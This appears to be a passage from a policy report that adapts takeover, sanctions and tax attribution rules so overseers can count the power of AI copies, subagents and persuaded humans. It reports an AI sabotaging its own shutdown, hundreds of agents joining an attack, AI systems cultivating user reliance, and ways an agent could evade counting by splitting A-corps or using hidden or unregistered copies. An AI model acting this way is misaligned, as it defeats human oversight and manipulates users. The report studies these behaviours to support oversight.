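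American law has a similar rule for disclosure. Under section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of a public company's voting shares must report it. Two or more people who act as a "group" to acquire, hold or dispose of shares count as one person, so two funds with 3% each may have to report together. The statute has no list of presumed members. Someone who alleges a group has to show that its members agreed to act together, although the agreement can be informal and the evidence circumstantial. The Securities and Exchange Commission said in guidance from October 2023 that shareholders who merely exchange views have not formed a group.

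### How shareholders rebut the presumption

A pension scheme can normally rebut the British presumption by showing that an independent manager has absolute discretion over its shares, including how to vote them and whether to accept an offer. If the trustees kept some power to intervene, the scheme can still rebut the presumption as long as they don't use that power.

Large organisations can also have the presumption dropped for some of their arms. Suppose one arm of a bank invests in a company set up to make a bid. If the stake is 10% or less, the Takeover Panel will normally drop the presumption for the bank's other arms once it is satisfied that they are independent. If the stake is between 10% and 30%, the Panel may do so, depending on the circumstances.

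The Panel can still require someone who has rebutted a presumption to report their dealings privately. Once it has ruled that a group is acting in concert, it wants clear evidence before accepting that the group has broken up.

### Parallel conduct without an agreement

Apart from the published examples and experiments, the cases and figures from here on are new applications of the law.

Suppose twenty unconnected fund managers each use an instance of the same model. Each instance recommends the same small mining company, and each manager buys 2% of it, so together they own 40%. No manager has heard of the others, so there is no agreement or understanding between them, and the Takeover Code would not add their shares together. Nobody has to report under section 13(d) either, because each stake is below 5%.

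The law has a good reason for this: investors often reach the same conclusion from the same annual report, and they would stop buying shares if agreeing could oblige them to bid for the whole company. But when the mining company next elects directors, twenty instances with the same weights will read the same proposals. If the managers follow their advice, a single policy will decide 40% of the votes.

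Copies can also coordinate without contact. Suppose each instance favors removing a director, but a failed attempt would damage its fund's relationship with the company. Human shareholders would have to contact one another to find out whether they had enough votes. An instance can predict its own vote and assume that a copy with the same ballot paper would vote the same way. Proof that shareholders never communicated is therefore strong evidence against concerted action if they are people, but weak evidence if they are copies.

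Takeover law may soon recognise something slightly closer to this. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Takeover Panel consultation miscellaneous Code amendments* (2026) reports that the Panel has proposed extending the presumption to agreements that oblige a shareholder to follow the board's recommendation when voting on directors, unless the agreement contains certain exceptions. A shareholder bound by such an agreement doesn't need to discuss any particular vote, because the vote is settled in advance. Shared weights can also settle conduct in advance, but no copy agreed to have them. A designer who wants to count copies must therefore drop the requirement of an agreement, which is the core of the legal definition.

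### The eighteen Claudes

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story set in 2030 to illustrate the problem. A householder lets Claude, Anthropic's AI model, improve a slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, and they consult several other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The problem is whether the eighteen Claudes are one agent, because they began as identical copies, or eighteen, because each has its own tasks and memories.

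The article distinguishes two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects an AI system's action to the human responsible for it. Thick identity divides AI systems into stable units that each have a coherent set of goals. Thin identity doesn't help with a power penalty, because it connects all twenty-one instances at the investment firm to the same firm. Thick identity is closer to what the penalty's designer needs.

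To show why goals matter, Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's crimes and sign her own property over to Betty to keep it from the victims, so the law has to treat them as one agent.

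The second pair of twins would also defeat a power penalty. An agent that cares only whether its goal is achieved loses nothing by letting a copy hold the money, since the copy will spend it in the same way, but an agent that wants to be the one that achieves the goal does lose something. Philosophers call the second kind of goal indexical because "I" refers to whichever instance has the goal, so two identical copies with such a goal may be rivals.

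An overseer could test for this by offering an instance a choice between $1,000 for its own budget and $1,500 for a copy's. An instance that chooses the $1,500 may value the copy's money as much as its own. It may also just want the firm to have more money, so the overseer should repeat the offer with a different model in place of the copy. If the instance gives up its own $1,000 only for copies, that is evidence for treating the instance and its copies as one unit.

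### Four facts that could trigger a presumption

A copy of an AI agent can share only the original's weights, its weights and instructions, or the whole conversation so far. Any of these could trigger a presumption, and so could a shared goal.

| Shared fact | How an overseer checks it | Whom it wrongly joins | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Compares the model files | Copies working for opponents | Different models with the same goal |
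| Instructions | Compares the prompts | Copies with the same wording but different clients | Copies with the same aim in different words |
| Memory | Reads the access records | Copies that open a shared file and ignore it | Copies that coordinate without contact |
| Goal | Infers it from behaviour | Strangers who want the same thing | Copies that hide what they want |

Shared weights are the easiest to check, but they don't settle whether two copies have the same goal. In an example from Arbel and colleagues, a user wants one copy of Claude to book a flight to Istanbul, while another has instructions to send the user to Copenhagen. Both copies might be content with any destination, or each might fight for its own. Arbel and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to say which.

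Identical instructions can also be misleading. Two copies told to "get the best price for your client" have opposed interests if one represents the buyer of a house and the other represents the seller.

Shared memory is the closest to the kind of agreement covered by takeover law, because one copy can leave a proposal and another can act on it. Suppose five of the firm's twenty instances read and write the same notes file as the research agent. A presumption based on memory would count their $250,000 toward the research agent and leave out the other $750,000. It would also give the agent a reason to stop using the file, which might make the agent less useful and its work harder to inspect.

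A shared goal matters most and is the hardest to establish. Arbel and colleagues point out that two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. Takeover law doesn't treat people as acting in concert just because they share a goal. According to Slaughter and May, shareholders who demand a meeting to replace a board are presumed to act in concert only once they have reached an agreement or understanding.

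Shared weights therefore seem the best basis for the presumption, provided the designer narrows it. Shared memory can strengthen the presumption, and evidence about goals can rebut it. This would follow *Akzo Nobel*, with shared weights in place of full ownership.

### Every deployment in the world

If shared weights alone trigger the presumption, it groups together every running instance of a model, wherever it is. If there were a million instances and each could spend $1,000, the designer would have to count the full $1 billion toward the power penalty of every instance, even one that helps a child with homework.

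Comparing the agent's action with doing nothing removes the $1 billion if the other instances would behave the same way in both cases. But the penalty is then too lenient, because each of the million instances could take an extra $100 and be penalized for only $100, although together they would have taken $100 million.

The Takeover Code avoids a similar problem by treating people as acting in concert only in relation to a particular company, so two banks can be partners in one takeover and competitors in the next. A designer could presume that copies act together only in relation to something they can all reach, such as an account, a company's shares or a computer network. The firm's twenty-one instances could all buy shares in the same small company, so the presumption would treat them as acting together in relation to that company. It would leave out the homework helper, which can't buy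 shares.

This limit works less well for agents with open access to the internet, since a million of them can reach the same websites. The designer would then have to ask whether their gains can be pooled. Someone could direct $100 million toward a single goal if each instance sent $100 to the same account, but not if each bought a $100 data subscription for its own user.

Copies that aren't running hold nothing. Arbel and colleagues compare stored weights to DNA in a test tube, because they can't act until someone supplies computing power. A designer could therefore leave stored copies out of the penalty unless the agent can start them.

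### Counting copies that partly agree

A presumption normally treats two people as acting together or as independent. Copies may be somewhere in between, and statistics offers a way to express this. Suppose $n$ copies each make the same kind of decision, their decisions vary equally, and any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The correlation is 0 if one copy's decision is no guide to another's, and 1 if they always match. If a single copy's decision has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their average is

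$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

The average of $m$ independent decisions has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent deciders that would produce the same variance:

$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For 100 copies with $\rho = 0.5$, this is 100 ÷ 50.5, or about 2.

| Correlation $\rho$ | 100 copies behave like |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 independent deciders |
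| 0.1 | about 9 |
| 0.5 | about 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

Adding more copies hardly helps, because $m$ never exceeds $1/\rho$, however large $n$ becomes. A million copies with a correlation of 0.5 still behave like about two deciders. A company that runs a hundred copies to check one another's work may have far fewer independent opinions than it thinks.

The same assumptions lead to a rule for the penalty. If one copy's decision changes by some amount, the best straight-line prediction is that another's changes by $\rho$ times as much. A designer could therefore count that fraction of each copy's money:

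$$H = h_0 + \rho\,(h_1 + \dots + h_k)$$

where $h_0$ is what the agent holds and $h_1$ to $h_k$ are the holdings of its $k$ copies. With $\rho = 0.5$, the research agent's total is $10,000 + 0.5 × $1 million, or $510,000.

Copies' actions can be correlated for reasons other than their shared weights. All twenty instances might sell shares when a war breaks out, but so would most traders. The overseer should therefore also measure the correlation between different models in the same situations. If pairs of copies have a correlation of 0.5 and pairs of unrelated models have one of 0.45, shared weights explain very little of the copies' correlation.

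The result also depends on which decisions the overseer measures. Copies might disagree about which shares to buy and still all accept an offer of unauthorised access to a rival's database. A correlation based on share purchases would then greatly understate the danger. The overseer needs to test decisions about gaining power, giving the copies the same variety of instructions and information that they have at work.

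### Experiments with copies

In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), Long and Teplica had four language models play a repeated public goods game, in which each player decides how much to put into a common pot that grows and is then shared equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping its own money. Telling the models that they were playing themselves, rather than another AI agent, changed how much they cooperated. Long and Teplica warn that such effects could increase or decrease cooperation.

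That is evidence against presuming that copies always help one another. It also means that a correlation measured while instances think they are dealing with strangers may not hold once they recognise a copy. But the game was simple and had little at stake, and it measured how models react to a description of the other player, which may differ from how they behave in a long project with real copies.

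In a second experiment, Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI systems, tested whether models would interfere with being turned off. In its initial tests, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt said that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies.

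The evidence for that is weak. The added sentence mentions copies, but it also tells the model that its own end is permanent, and either part could have caused the change. A better experiment would tell every model that this instance would never run again, and only half of them that another copy would carry on. If that half resisted less, concern for copies would be a more convincing explanation.

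### The agents that did not join the attack

In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack, METR counted about 1,200 agents in contact with one another, of which about 700 took part. A presumption based on contact would have grouped all 1,200 together, including the roughly 500 (42%) that took no part. A presumption based on shared weights would have done the same if they all ran the same model.

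Whether the presumption would have been wrong about these 500 agents depends on why they stayed out, which the count alone doesn't show. An agent that saw the plan and refused is good evidence against the presumption. An agent that was busy, or stopped running before the plan reached it, is no evidence either way. An agent that passed on a useful file without attacking anything may still have cooperated in the sense used in takeover law.

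The count also isn't enough to determine the correlation between the agents' decisions, because correlation depends on how decisions vary from one occasion to the next. A single attack that about 58% of the agents joined is compatible with either of two cases. In the first, about 58% of the agents join on every similar occasion, each deciding independently. The correlation is then 0, and 1,200 agents amount to 1,200 independent deciders. In the second, 58% join on one of ten similar occasions and nobody joins on the other nine. Knowing that one agent has joined then makes it much more likely that others have too. The correlation is about 0.56, and the 1,200 agents amount to fewer than two independent deciders.

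The sample is also biased. People investigated these agents because so many of them had attacked something, so the share that would join on an ordinary day is probably much lower than 58%.

The overseer could learn more by rerunning the 500 in a secure simulation, with the invitation clearly in view. If 450 accepted, their absence from the real attack was mostly an accident, and the presumption should stand. If only 50 accepted, most of the group has good evidence to rebut it. The Takeover Panel requires clear evidence that a concert party has broken up, and that standard is sensible here too. An agent that has exchanged files with attackers shouldn't escape the presumption just because it did nothing on one occasion.

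### A-corps

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity that would remove the need to decide which copies belong together. Humans would own this "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, and AI systems would run it. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued. An AI manager would hold a master digital key and could issue limited permissions to other systems. For example, one instance might be allowed to inspect network settings and another to make purchases of up to $100. A bank would check the permission without needing to know whether the two instances were "the same" agent.

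The paper predicts that thick identity will emerge from this arrangement. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, so a manager would give broad permissions only to systems that shared its goals. If it misjudged them, they would spend the A-corp's assets on other goals and the A-corp would fail. Over time, the surviving A-corps would behave like single agents with coherent goals.

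For a power penalty, the permissions are the most useful part of the proposal. They would give the overseer a reliable record of what each instance can spend, and a designer could use the $100 limit as it stands. A shared A-corp would connect Claude's seventeen copies to the original and the investment firm's twenty instances to each other. A record of which instance created which would also connect Claude's copies to the original, but it would not connect the firm's instances if staff started each one separately.

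However, an AI system can have permission to spend an A-corp's money without sharing its manager's goal. The article expects A-corps to hire AI systems with other goals and pay them by letting them use some of the company's resources. These hired systems would be inside the A-corp, while a copy with exactly the same goal as the manager might run a different A-corp. Selection is also too slow, because a badly organised A-corp might take months to run out of money, whereas a penalty has to be ready before the agent acts.

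The penalty would also give the agent a new reason to divide its assets. Arbel and colleagues doubt that AI systems would create large numbers of A-corps, because each would cost money to register and fund. But suppose an agent runs one with $2 million and faces a penalty based on that figure. If it splits the A-corp into four equal companies and puts identical copies of itself in charge of three, it has $500,000 and a quarter of the penalty. If the copies share a goal that isn't indexical, they will spend the other $1.5 million as the agent would have. To count that money, the designer would need a presumption that groups together A-corps run by the same model.

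## Attribution chains, tested on intermediaries

An agent's influence can pass through several intermediaries that have little in common. Suppose an agent pays a contractor, the contractor's software opens an account, and a third company's system uses the account to rent servers. Comparing model weights wouldn't connect the agent to the servers, because each system may run a different model. Tax and sanctions authorities often have to trace holdings through many layers of companies, and they use attribution chains to do it.

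### The 50 percent rule

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, lists people and companies, called blocked persons, whose property Americans must freeze. If the freeze covered only the names on the list, a blocked person could move everything into an unlisted company. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) therefore treats an entity as blocked if blocked persons own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. Because that entity is now blocked, any company in which it owns 50% or more is blocked too, and so on down the chain.

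OFAC adds up the stakes of all blocked persons, so two of them with 25% each are enough to block an entity. Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* explains that if blocked persons own less than half of an entity, OFAC disregards whatever that entity owns further down the chain. Suppose a blocked person owns 45% of company A and 30% of company B, and A owns 60% of B. A proportionate calculation gives the blocked person 27% + 30% = 57% of B, but OFAC counts only the 30%, so the rule doesn't block B.

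Under most sanctions programs, control alone doesn't trigger the rule either. If a blocked person runs a company but owns only 40% of it, OFAC advises caution and may add the company to its list later. Until then, Americans may deal with the company, but not with the blocked person through it.

### Section 318 of the US tax code

Section 318 of the Internal Revenue Code determines when a taxpayer counts as owning stock that someone else holds, for certain purposes such as taxing people who sell shares back to the company that issued them. Under the text in OpenJurist's *Subpart C*, anyone who owns at least 50% of a corporation by value counts as owning the stock it holds, in proportion to their stake. If the corporation has 100 shares in another company, someone with 60% of the corporation counts as owning 60 of them, and someone with 49% counts as owning none. Partnerships have no such threshold,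 so a partner with a 10% interest counts as owning 10 of the partnership's 100 shares.

Stock can also pass downward. According to govinfo's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code*, a corporation counts as owning all the stock that belongs to anyone who owns at least half of the corporation. The code bars stock attributed this way from passing back up to another owner, although it lets stock continue upward through a series of parent companies. Suppose two strangers each own half of a corporation, and one of them has 100 shares in an airline. The corporation counts as owning the 100 shares. Without the limit, the other stranger would count as owning 50 of them.

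As PolicyRisk's *Title 26, Internal Revenue Code* summarises it, stock that counts as someone's because of a family tie also can't be attributed to another relative through a second family tie. For example, a father's shares count as his daughter's, but they don't then count as her husband's through her.

Under a Treasury regulation reproduced by Tax Notes, stock that could be attributed to a person by two routes counts only once, by whichever route gives the larger total. An option to buy stock counts as owning the stock, and so does an option to acquire such an option. The AI equivalent would be an agent that has no access to an account but can approve its own request for access.

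Section 318 and OFAC's 50 percent rule are both still in force. The latest change to section 318 listed in OpenJurist's amendment notes dates from 2005 and only updated a cross-reference. OFAC added guidance on sham transactions in March 2026 but left the 50 percent rule in place.

### One chain under three rules

Suppose A owns 60% of B, B owns 60% of C, and C owns 60% of D. B, C and D each hold 100 shares in an outside company.

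If A is a blocked person, the 50 percent rule blocks B, then C, then D. A power penalty that followed this rule would attribute all 300 shares to A. Section 318 attributes 60 of B's shares to A. C's shares pass to B and then to A, losing 40% each time, which leaves 36. D's shares pass through one more company, which leaves 21.6. The total under section 318 is 117.6 shares.

A third method is to multiply the stakes without any threshold. It gives the same result as section 318 until A's stake in B falls below half:

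| Rule | A owns 60% of B | A owns 50% of B | A owns 49% of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, as in the 50 percent rule | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Proportional above a threshold, as in section 318 | 117.6 | 98 | 0 |
| Plain multiplication | 117.6 | 98 | 96.04 |

At 49%, plain multiplication gives 49 + 29.4 + 17.64 = 96.04. The tax code sometimes multiplies this way too. Part of section 304, which covers sales of stock between related companies, applies section 318 "without regard to the 50 percent limitation" (quoted in Yes Virginia Beach's *Section 304 Corporation Acquisitions*).

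Under OFAC's guidance, if a blocked person owns 60% of a company, that company is itself blocked, and if it owns 60% of a second company, the second is blocked too. National Law Review's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule*, a guide for practitioners, multiplies 60% by 60% and concludes that the blocked person effectively owns 36% of the second company. Someone who compared that figure with the 50% threshold, confusing the cascade with multiplication, would wrongly clear the second company.

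The choice of method for a power penalty depends on whether the penalty should measure A's share of the gains or what A can direct. A receives 60% of whatever B pays out, but if a simple majority decides everything, A can direct all of B and, through B, all of C and D. The cascade is then the better measure of A's power. Multiplication would badly understate it in a long chain. After ten stakes of 60%, multiplication would attribute only 0.6% of the last company's holdings to A, even though A could still choose what that company did with all of them.

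When A owns less than half of B, every rule in the table can give the wrong answer. If one other investor owns the remaining 51% of B, A may have no power over B, and zero is the right answer. If thousands of small investors own the 51% and few of them vote, A can probably direct all 300 shares.

A designer could keep the cascade and remove its jump by letting a link's weight rise gradually. For example, the weight could be 0 for stakes up to 40%, then rise in a straight line to 1 at 60%. With 49% of B, A would be charged with 45% of the 300 shares, or 135. With 50%, the charge would be 150. The agent would gain much less by stopping just short of half, but the designer would have to justify choosing 40% and 60%.

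### When a chain forms a loop

Companies sometimes own shares in each other, so a chain can return to a company it has already passed through. Matrix algebra handles this. Write $w_{ij}$ for the fraction of entity $j$ that entity $i$ owns, and collect these fractions in a table $W$. Multiplying $W$ by itself gives the stakes that pass through exactly two links, multiplying again gives three, and so on. The total is

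$$T = W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots = W(I - W)^{-1}$$

where

- $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere;
- the exponent $-1$ means the matrix inverse, the counterpart of dividing by a number.

This is the same step as adding $r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots$ to get $r/(1-r)$ when $r$ is between 0 and 1. To find what an entity is charged with, the designer multiplies each number in its row of $T$ by the matching entity's holdings and adds the results. For the chain from A to D, the row is 0.6, 0.36 and 0.216, which gives 117.6 again.

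Suppose A owns 60% of B, B owns 50% of C, and C owns 20% of B. The direct paths give A 60% of B and 30% of C. C's stake in B gives A another 6% of B, and through it another 3% of C. Each further trip around the loop adds a tenth as much as the one before, so A ends up with 66.7% of B and 33.3% of C. If B and C each hold 100 units, A's attributed total is 100 units, compared with 90 from the direct paths alone.

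The other investors own 20% of B and 50% of C. A calculation that ignores the loop attributes only 180 of the 200 units to A and these investors together, while the matrix formula attributes all 200, each counted once.

The formula works well for ownership because nobody can sell more than 100% of a company. Access to an account has no such limit, since ten agents can each have a password that lets them spend everything in it. If an agent and its subagent have each other's passwords, both links have a weight of 1, so the sum grows forever and the inverse doesn't exist. For access, the designer should instead find the strongest path from the agent to each account and count the account once. The Treasury regulation on double counting takes a similar approach.

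### Links between AI systems

AI systems don't usually own shares in one another, so a designer needs other links, four of which are likely to leave records. The weights below are suggestions, since neither of the American rules covers links like these.

| The agent's link to another system | Where an overseer could look | Possible weight |
|---|---|---|
| Created it | Launch logs | 1 until somebody else can redirect it, then 0 |
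| Funded it | Payment records | The agent's share of its money |
| Gave it credentials | Access records | The share of its resources that it reaches with them |
| Instructs it | Message logs | The fraction of the agent's instructions it follows |

Suppose a subagent has $100,000. The research agent created it, but the firm's engineers can now redirect it. The research agent provided 30% of the subagent's money and the credentials for half of its accounts, and the subagent follows 90% of the research agent's instructions. These links attribute $0 to the research agent for creation, $30,000 for funding, $50,000 for credentials and $90,000 for instructions. Adding them would attribute $170,000 to the research agent, more than the subagent has. If the designer uses only the strongest link, the figure is $90,000.

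The type of link also affects how to treat longer chains. Multiplication makes sense for instructions, because some are lost at each step. If each of three systems follows 90% of the instructions it receives, and the failures are unrelated, about 73% of the agent's instructions reach the end of the chain. Credentials needn't weaken this way, because a password passed through three systems still opens the account.

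Funding is the least reliable of the four. A customer may provide 80% of a small supplier's income without being able to direct its spending, while an agent that pays 2% of a subagent's costs may write all of the subagent's instructions. The 50 percent rule uses ownership partly because shares usually carry votes, which payments do not.

### Replicants and collections

A designer who wants to use these links needs reliable records of them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which would keep some of those records. A registry would link every AI agent to a person or company legally responsible for it. The system is meant to settle liability and rights, but the same records could also be used in a power penalty.

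Any agent that another agent creates is a "replicant", whether it is a copy or a subagent with a different job. An agent and its replicants form a "collection". From its first act, each replicant would have its own registry entry under its creator's. Its credential would derive from its creator's and could not grant permissions the creator lacks. Rules written in advance would limit how many replicants an agent may create, how many levels deep delegation may go and how much each replicant may spend.

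The result would be a family tree that a computer can follow, including the direction of each link. Direction matters because an agent can usually control its replicants but they can't control it. The downward part of section 318 would attribute to each replicant everything its creator has, which would be a mistake here unless the replicant can draw on those resources.

Nayebi's rules for subagents limit each agent separately, which can still allow a large total. If an agent may spend $100,000 and creates nine replicants with the same limit, the ten agents could together spend $1 million. The proposal therefore includes a second set of limits for the collection as a whole. If the collective spending limit were $300,000, the designer could count that amount as the first agent's spending power.

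The registry is still a proposal, and Blycha and colleagues list its protocol specification and empirical testing among the open questions. Existing standards record less than the registry would. The Model Context Protocol covers how agents connect to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol covers how they communicate with each other. Products such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID manage agents' identities and permissions. According to Blycha and colleagues, current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether someone validly granted its authority.

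That gap is serious for a court but less so for a power penalty, because an agent with a working password can use it whether or not anyone had the right to issue it. Credentials are therefore the link a designer could most easily use today. The other links are harder to follow. A message log shows that an agent sent an instruction, but the overseer has to compare it with what the recipient then did. Approvals can also be hard to trace. Blycha and colleagues point out that when someone uses Slack to approve an agent's request for more access, the approval is stored separately from the permission it changed and can be edited or deleted.

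Chains that cross between organisations are probably the hardest to reconstruct. In October 2026, three leading British AI researchers wrote to the UK's Minister for AI to recommend shared standards for identity and delegation. Blycha and colleagues quote their letter as saying that an agent should be able to "prove whom it acts for and show the limits of its authority". The researchers would have little need to ask for this if agents could already do it reliably everywhere.

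### Links that nobody recorded

Once a designer has chosen the weights, an attribution chain needs no further judgement. Two overseers with the same records will get the same number, and the developer can check it. Neither overseer has to guess what an intermediary would do in an imagined situation. But they need the records, and collecting them can be the main difficulty. The US Commerce Department adopted its own 50% rule for exports in 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postpones it until 10 January 2027. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that, once the rule applies, exporters will have to find out who owns a customer as well as check the customer's name against the government's list.

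Complete records can also mislead. Mondaq's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live The 50% Rule* describes GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm that managed investments for Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian oligarch under US sanctions. The firm had a legal opinion that the investing entity wasn't blocked, because no blocked person owned half of it. In June 2025, OFAC announced a penalty of about $216 million. It found that GVA knew Kerimov still had an interest in the shares, partly because the firm's senior managers had dealt with him and his nephew in person.

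OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes blocked persons who give up property "on paper only". Similarly, a registry might record that the research agent handed its trading program to the firm's engineers, while the program still responded to a phrase that only the agent knew. The calculation would give zero even though every recorded link was accurate.

A missing record has the same effect. In Arbel and colleagues' story, set in 2030, the householder asks Claude to find out what went wrong with the network. Some of the agents involved shut down months earlier, and nobody claims the instance of Claude that authorised one of the connections. An A-corp's digital certificate could identify the company behind an action only if the agent used the certificate.

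Unregistered replicants are a particular problem. Blycha and colleagues propose that banks and other businesses in the system refuse to deal with them, which would limit what they could obtain. But nobody could stop an agent from copying an open-weight model, which anyone can download, onto hardware outside the system. The copy would not be registered under its creator, so it would add nothing to the creator's total.

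An overseer could look for hidden links by removing the recorded ones in a simulation. Suppose the contractor in the server example stops receiving the agent's money, credentials and messages, but its software keeps renting servers and letting the agent use them. There may be an explanation unrelated to the agent, such as another customer who pays for the same service. If the overseer finds no such explanation, the agent probably has a connection to the contractor that the records don't show.

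## Influence over persuaded humans

When a person takes an agent's advice, there may be no link for an attribution chain to follow. For example, no record of passwords or shares would connect the research agent to the loyal client's $5 million. British company law has two tests for similar influence, because the person who really runs a company sometimes holds no office in it.

### Shadow directors and significant influence

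Section 251 of the Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director as someone whose directions or instructions the directors are "accustomed to act" on. The Court of Appeal explained the definition in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverill and another* (2000), a case about banning people from running companies. Lord Justice Morritt wrote that the definition is meant to identify people with "real influence" in a company's affairs, even if their influence doesn't extend to all of them. A court considers what the person communicated and what the directors then did, whatever either side called the communication. Advice can count if the directors usually took it, even if they decided for themselves when the person gave none.

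Influence over one director isn't enough to make someone a shadow director. In *Lord v Sinai Securities Ltd and others* (2004), the High Court required that all the directors, or "a consistent majority of them", be accustomed to following the person's instructions. Witney, writing on the duties of shadow directors, concludes that it is quite hard to become one.

The other test comes from the UK's register of people with significant control. Companies must tell Companies House, the national registry, who holds more than 25% of their shares or votes or can choose most of the board. They must also report anyone else who has "significant influence or control". Under the UK government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026), a person has control if they can direct a company's activities, and significant influence if they can ensure that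 the company generally does what they want. For example, a founder who has sold most of their shares may still have significant influence if the majority shareholders always or almost always follow their advice on how to vote. Unlike the accounting test in IFRS 10, this test doesn't require the founder to gain anything.

Both tests exempt professional advisers. The guidance's list includes lawyers, accountants, investment managers and financial advisers, and it also exempts someone who makes a one-off recommendation to shareholders. This is probably because a sensible board nearly always follows its lawyer's advice, and lawyers would stop giving firm advice if that made them directors. Witney describes a similar worry that lenders and large shareholders might reconsider their dealings with companies if they could become shadow directors by accident.

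Under the guidance, an adviser can lose the exemption if the role differs materially from how people usually understand it, or if advising is one of several ways the person can exert influence.

### A model of an AI that only gives advice

Neither legal test produces a number. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers one, the influence coefficient ε, which is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. In each round, the AI sends a message and the person acts:

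$$\Pr(\text{next state is } y) = (1-\varepsilon_t)\,T_0(y) + \varepsilon_t\,D(y)$$

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t) - \delta\,\varepsilon_t$$

where

- $\varepsilon_t$ is the influence coefficient in round $t$, and $y$ is any state that the person's affairs could reach next;
- $T_0(y)$ is the probability of $y$ if the person does what they would have done anyway;
- $D(y)$ is the probability of $y$ if the person does what the message directs;
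- $\eta$ is how strongly the message cultivates reliance, which is high for flattering or engaging messages;
- $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades.

In the first equation, the person follows the message with probability ε and otherwise ignores it. In the second, ε changes, because the AI's messages can make the person rely on the AI more.

The coefficient also limits the AI's power over a single decision. Write $P_0$ for the probability of some outcome without the AI, $P_m$ for its probability if the person obeyed message $m$, and $P_\varepsilon$ for its actual probability. Then

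$$P_\varepsilon - P_0 = \varepsilon\,(P_m - P_0)$$

Since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, no message can change the chance of any outcome by more than ε. If ε is 0.2 and the client would never buy a particular bond unprompted, the agent's best message can raise the chance of a purchase to 20%.

Suppose ε starts at 0.1, every message cultivates reliance at a rate of 0.1, and reliance fades at 0.05. After one round,

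$$\varepsilon = 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 - 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.185$$

After ten rounds, ε is about 0.56. It eventually settles at $\eta/(\eta+\delta)$ = 0.1/0.15, or 2/3, where each round's gain equals its loss. If the AI then stops cultivating reliance, ε takes about 14 rounds to halve.

### When cultivating reliance pays

An AI might cultivate reliance simply because users' approval determines its reward. Oberman assumes that a reliant user questions answers less and rates them higher. In one example, a message that cultivates reliance initially earns 0.1 points less approval than a plain answer because it is slightly less useful. It also raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 points of approval in every later round. Each round of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.95, and reliance doesn't fade during a session.

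If the user's reliance resets to zero after 15 rounds, a cultivating message in the first round leads to later approval worth 0.097 points, which is less than the agent gives up by sending it. The best policy therefore never cultivates reliance in 15-round sessions. If the reset comes after 16 rounds, the later approval is worth 0.102 points, which is more than the agent gives up, so the best policy does cultivate reliance.

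That switch has little effect in a 16-round session. A second cultivating message would reduce the AI's total reward, so the AI sends one and ε reaches only 0.01. But if the relationship never resets, under Oberman's formulas the AI cultivates reliance for 64 rounds in a row and stops when ε is about 0.47. The same AI with the same reward is almost harmless in short sessions but acquires substantial influence in a long relationship, which a single check of ε at launch would miss.

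Oberman also examines a fixed cap on ε, which limits how much control a person can lose from then on, and resets, which remove the incentive to encourage reliance if they are frequent enough. Neither safeguard undoes what the AI has already steered the person into doing.

No data support the model, and Oberman calls its treatment of reliance a caricature, since people trust an adviser more on some subjects than on others. The model covers only people who follow the message's directions, so it leaves out a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and chooses a different route. It also leaves out changes in what people want and the loss of skill that comes from relying on advice.

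### How well AI systems persuade people

The best recent evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first posted in June 2026 and since revised. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They didn't know whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

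| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | About 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points in the same experiment.

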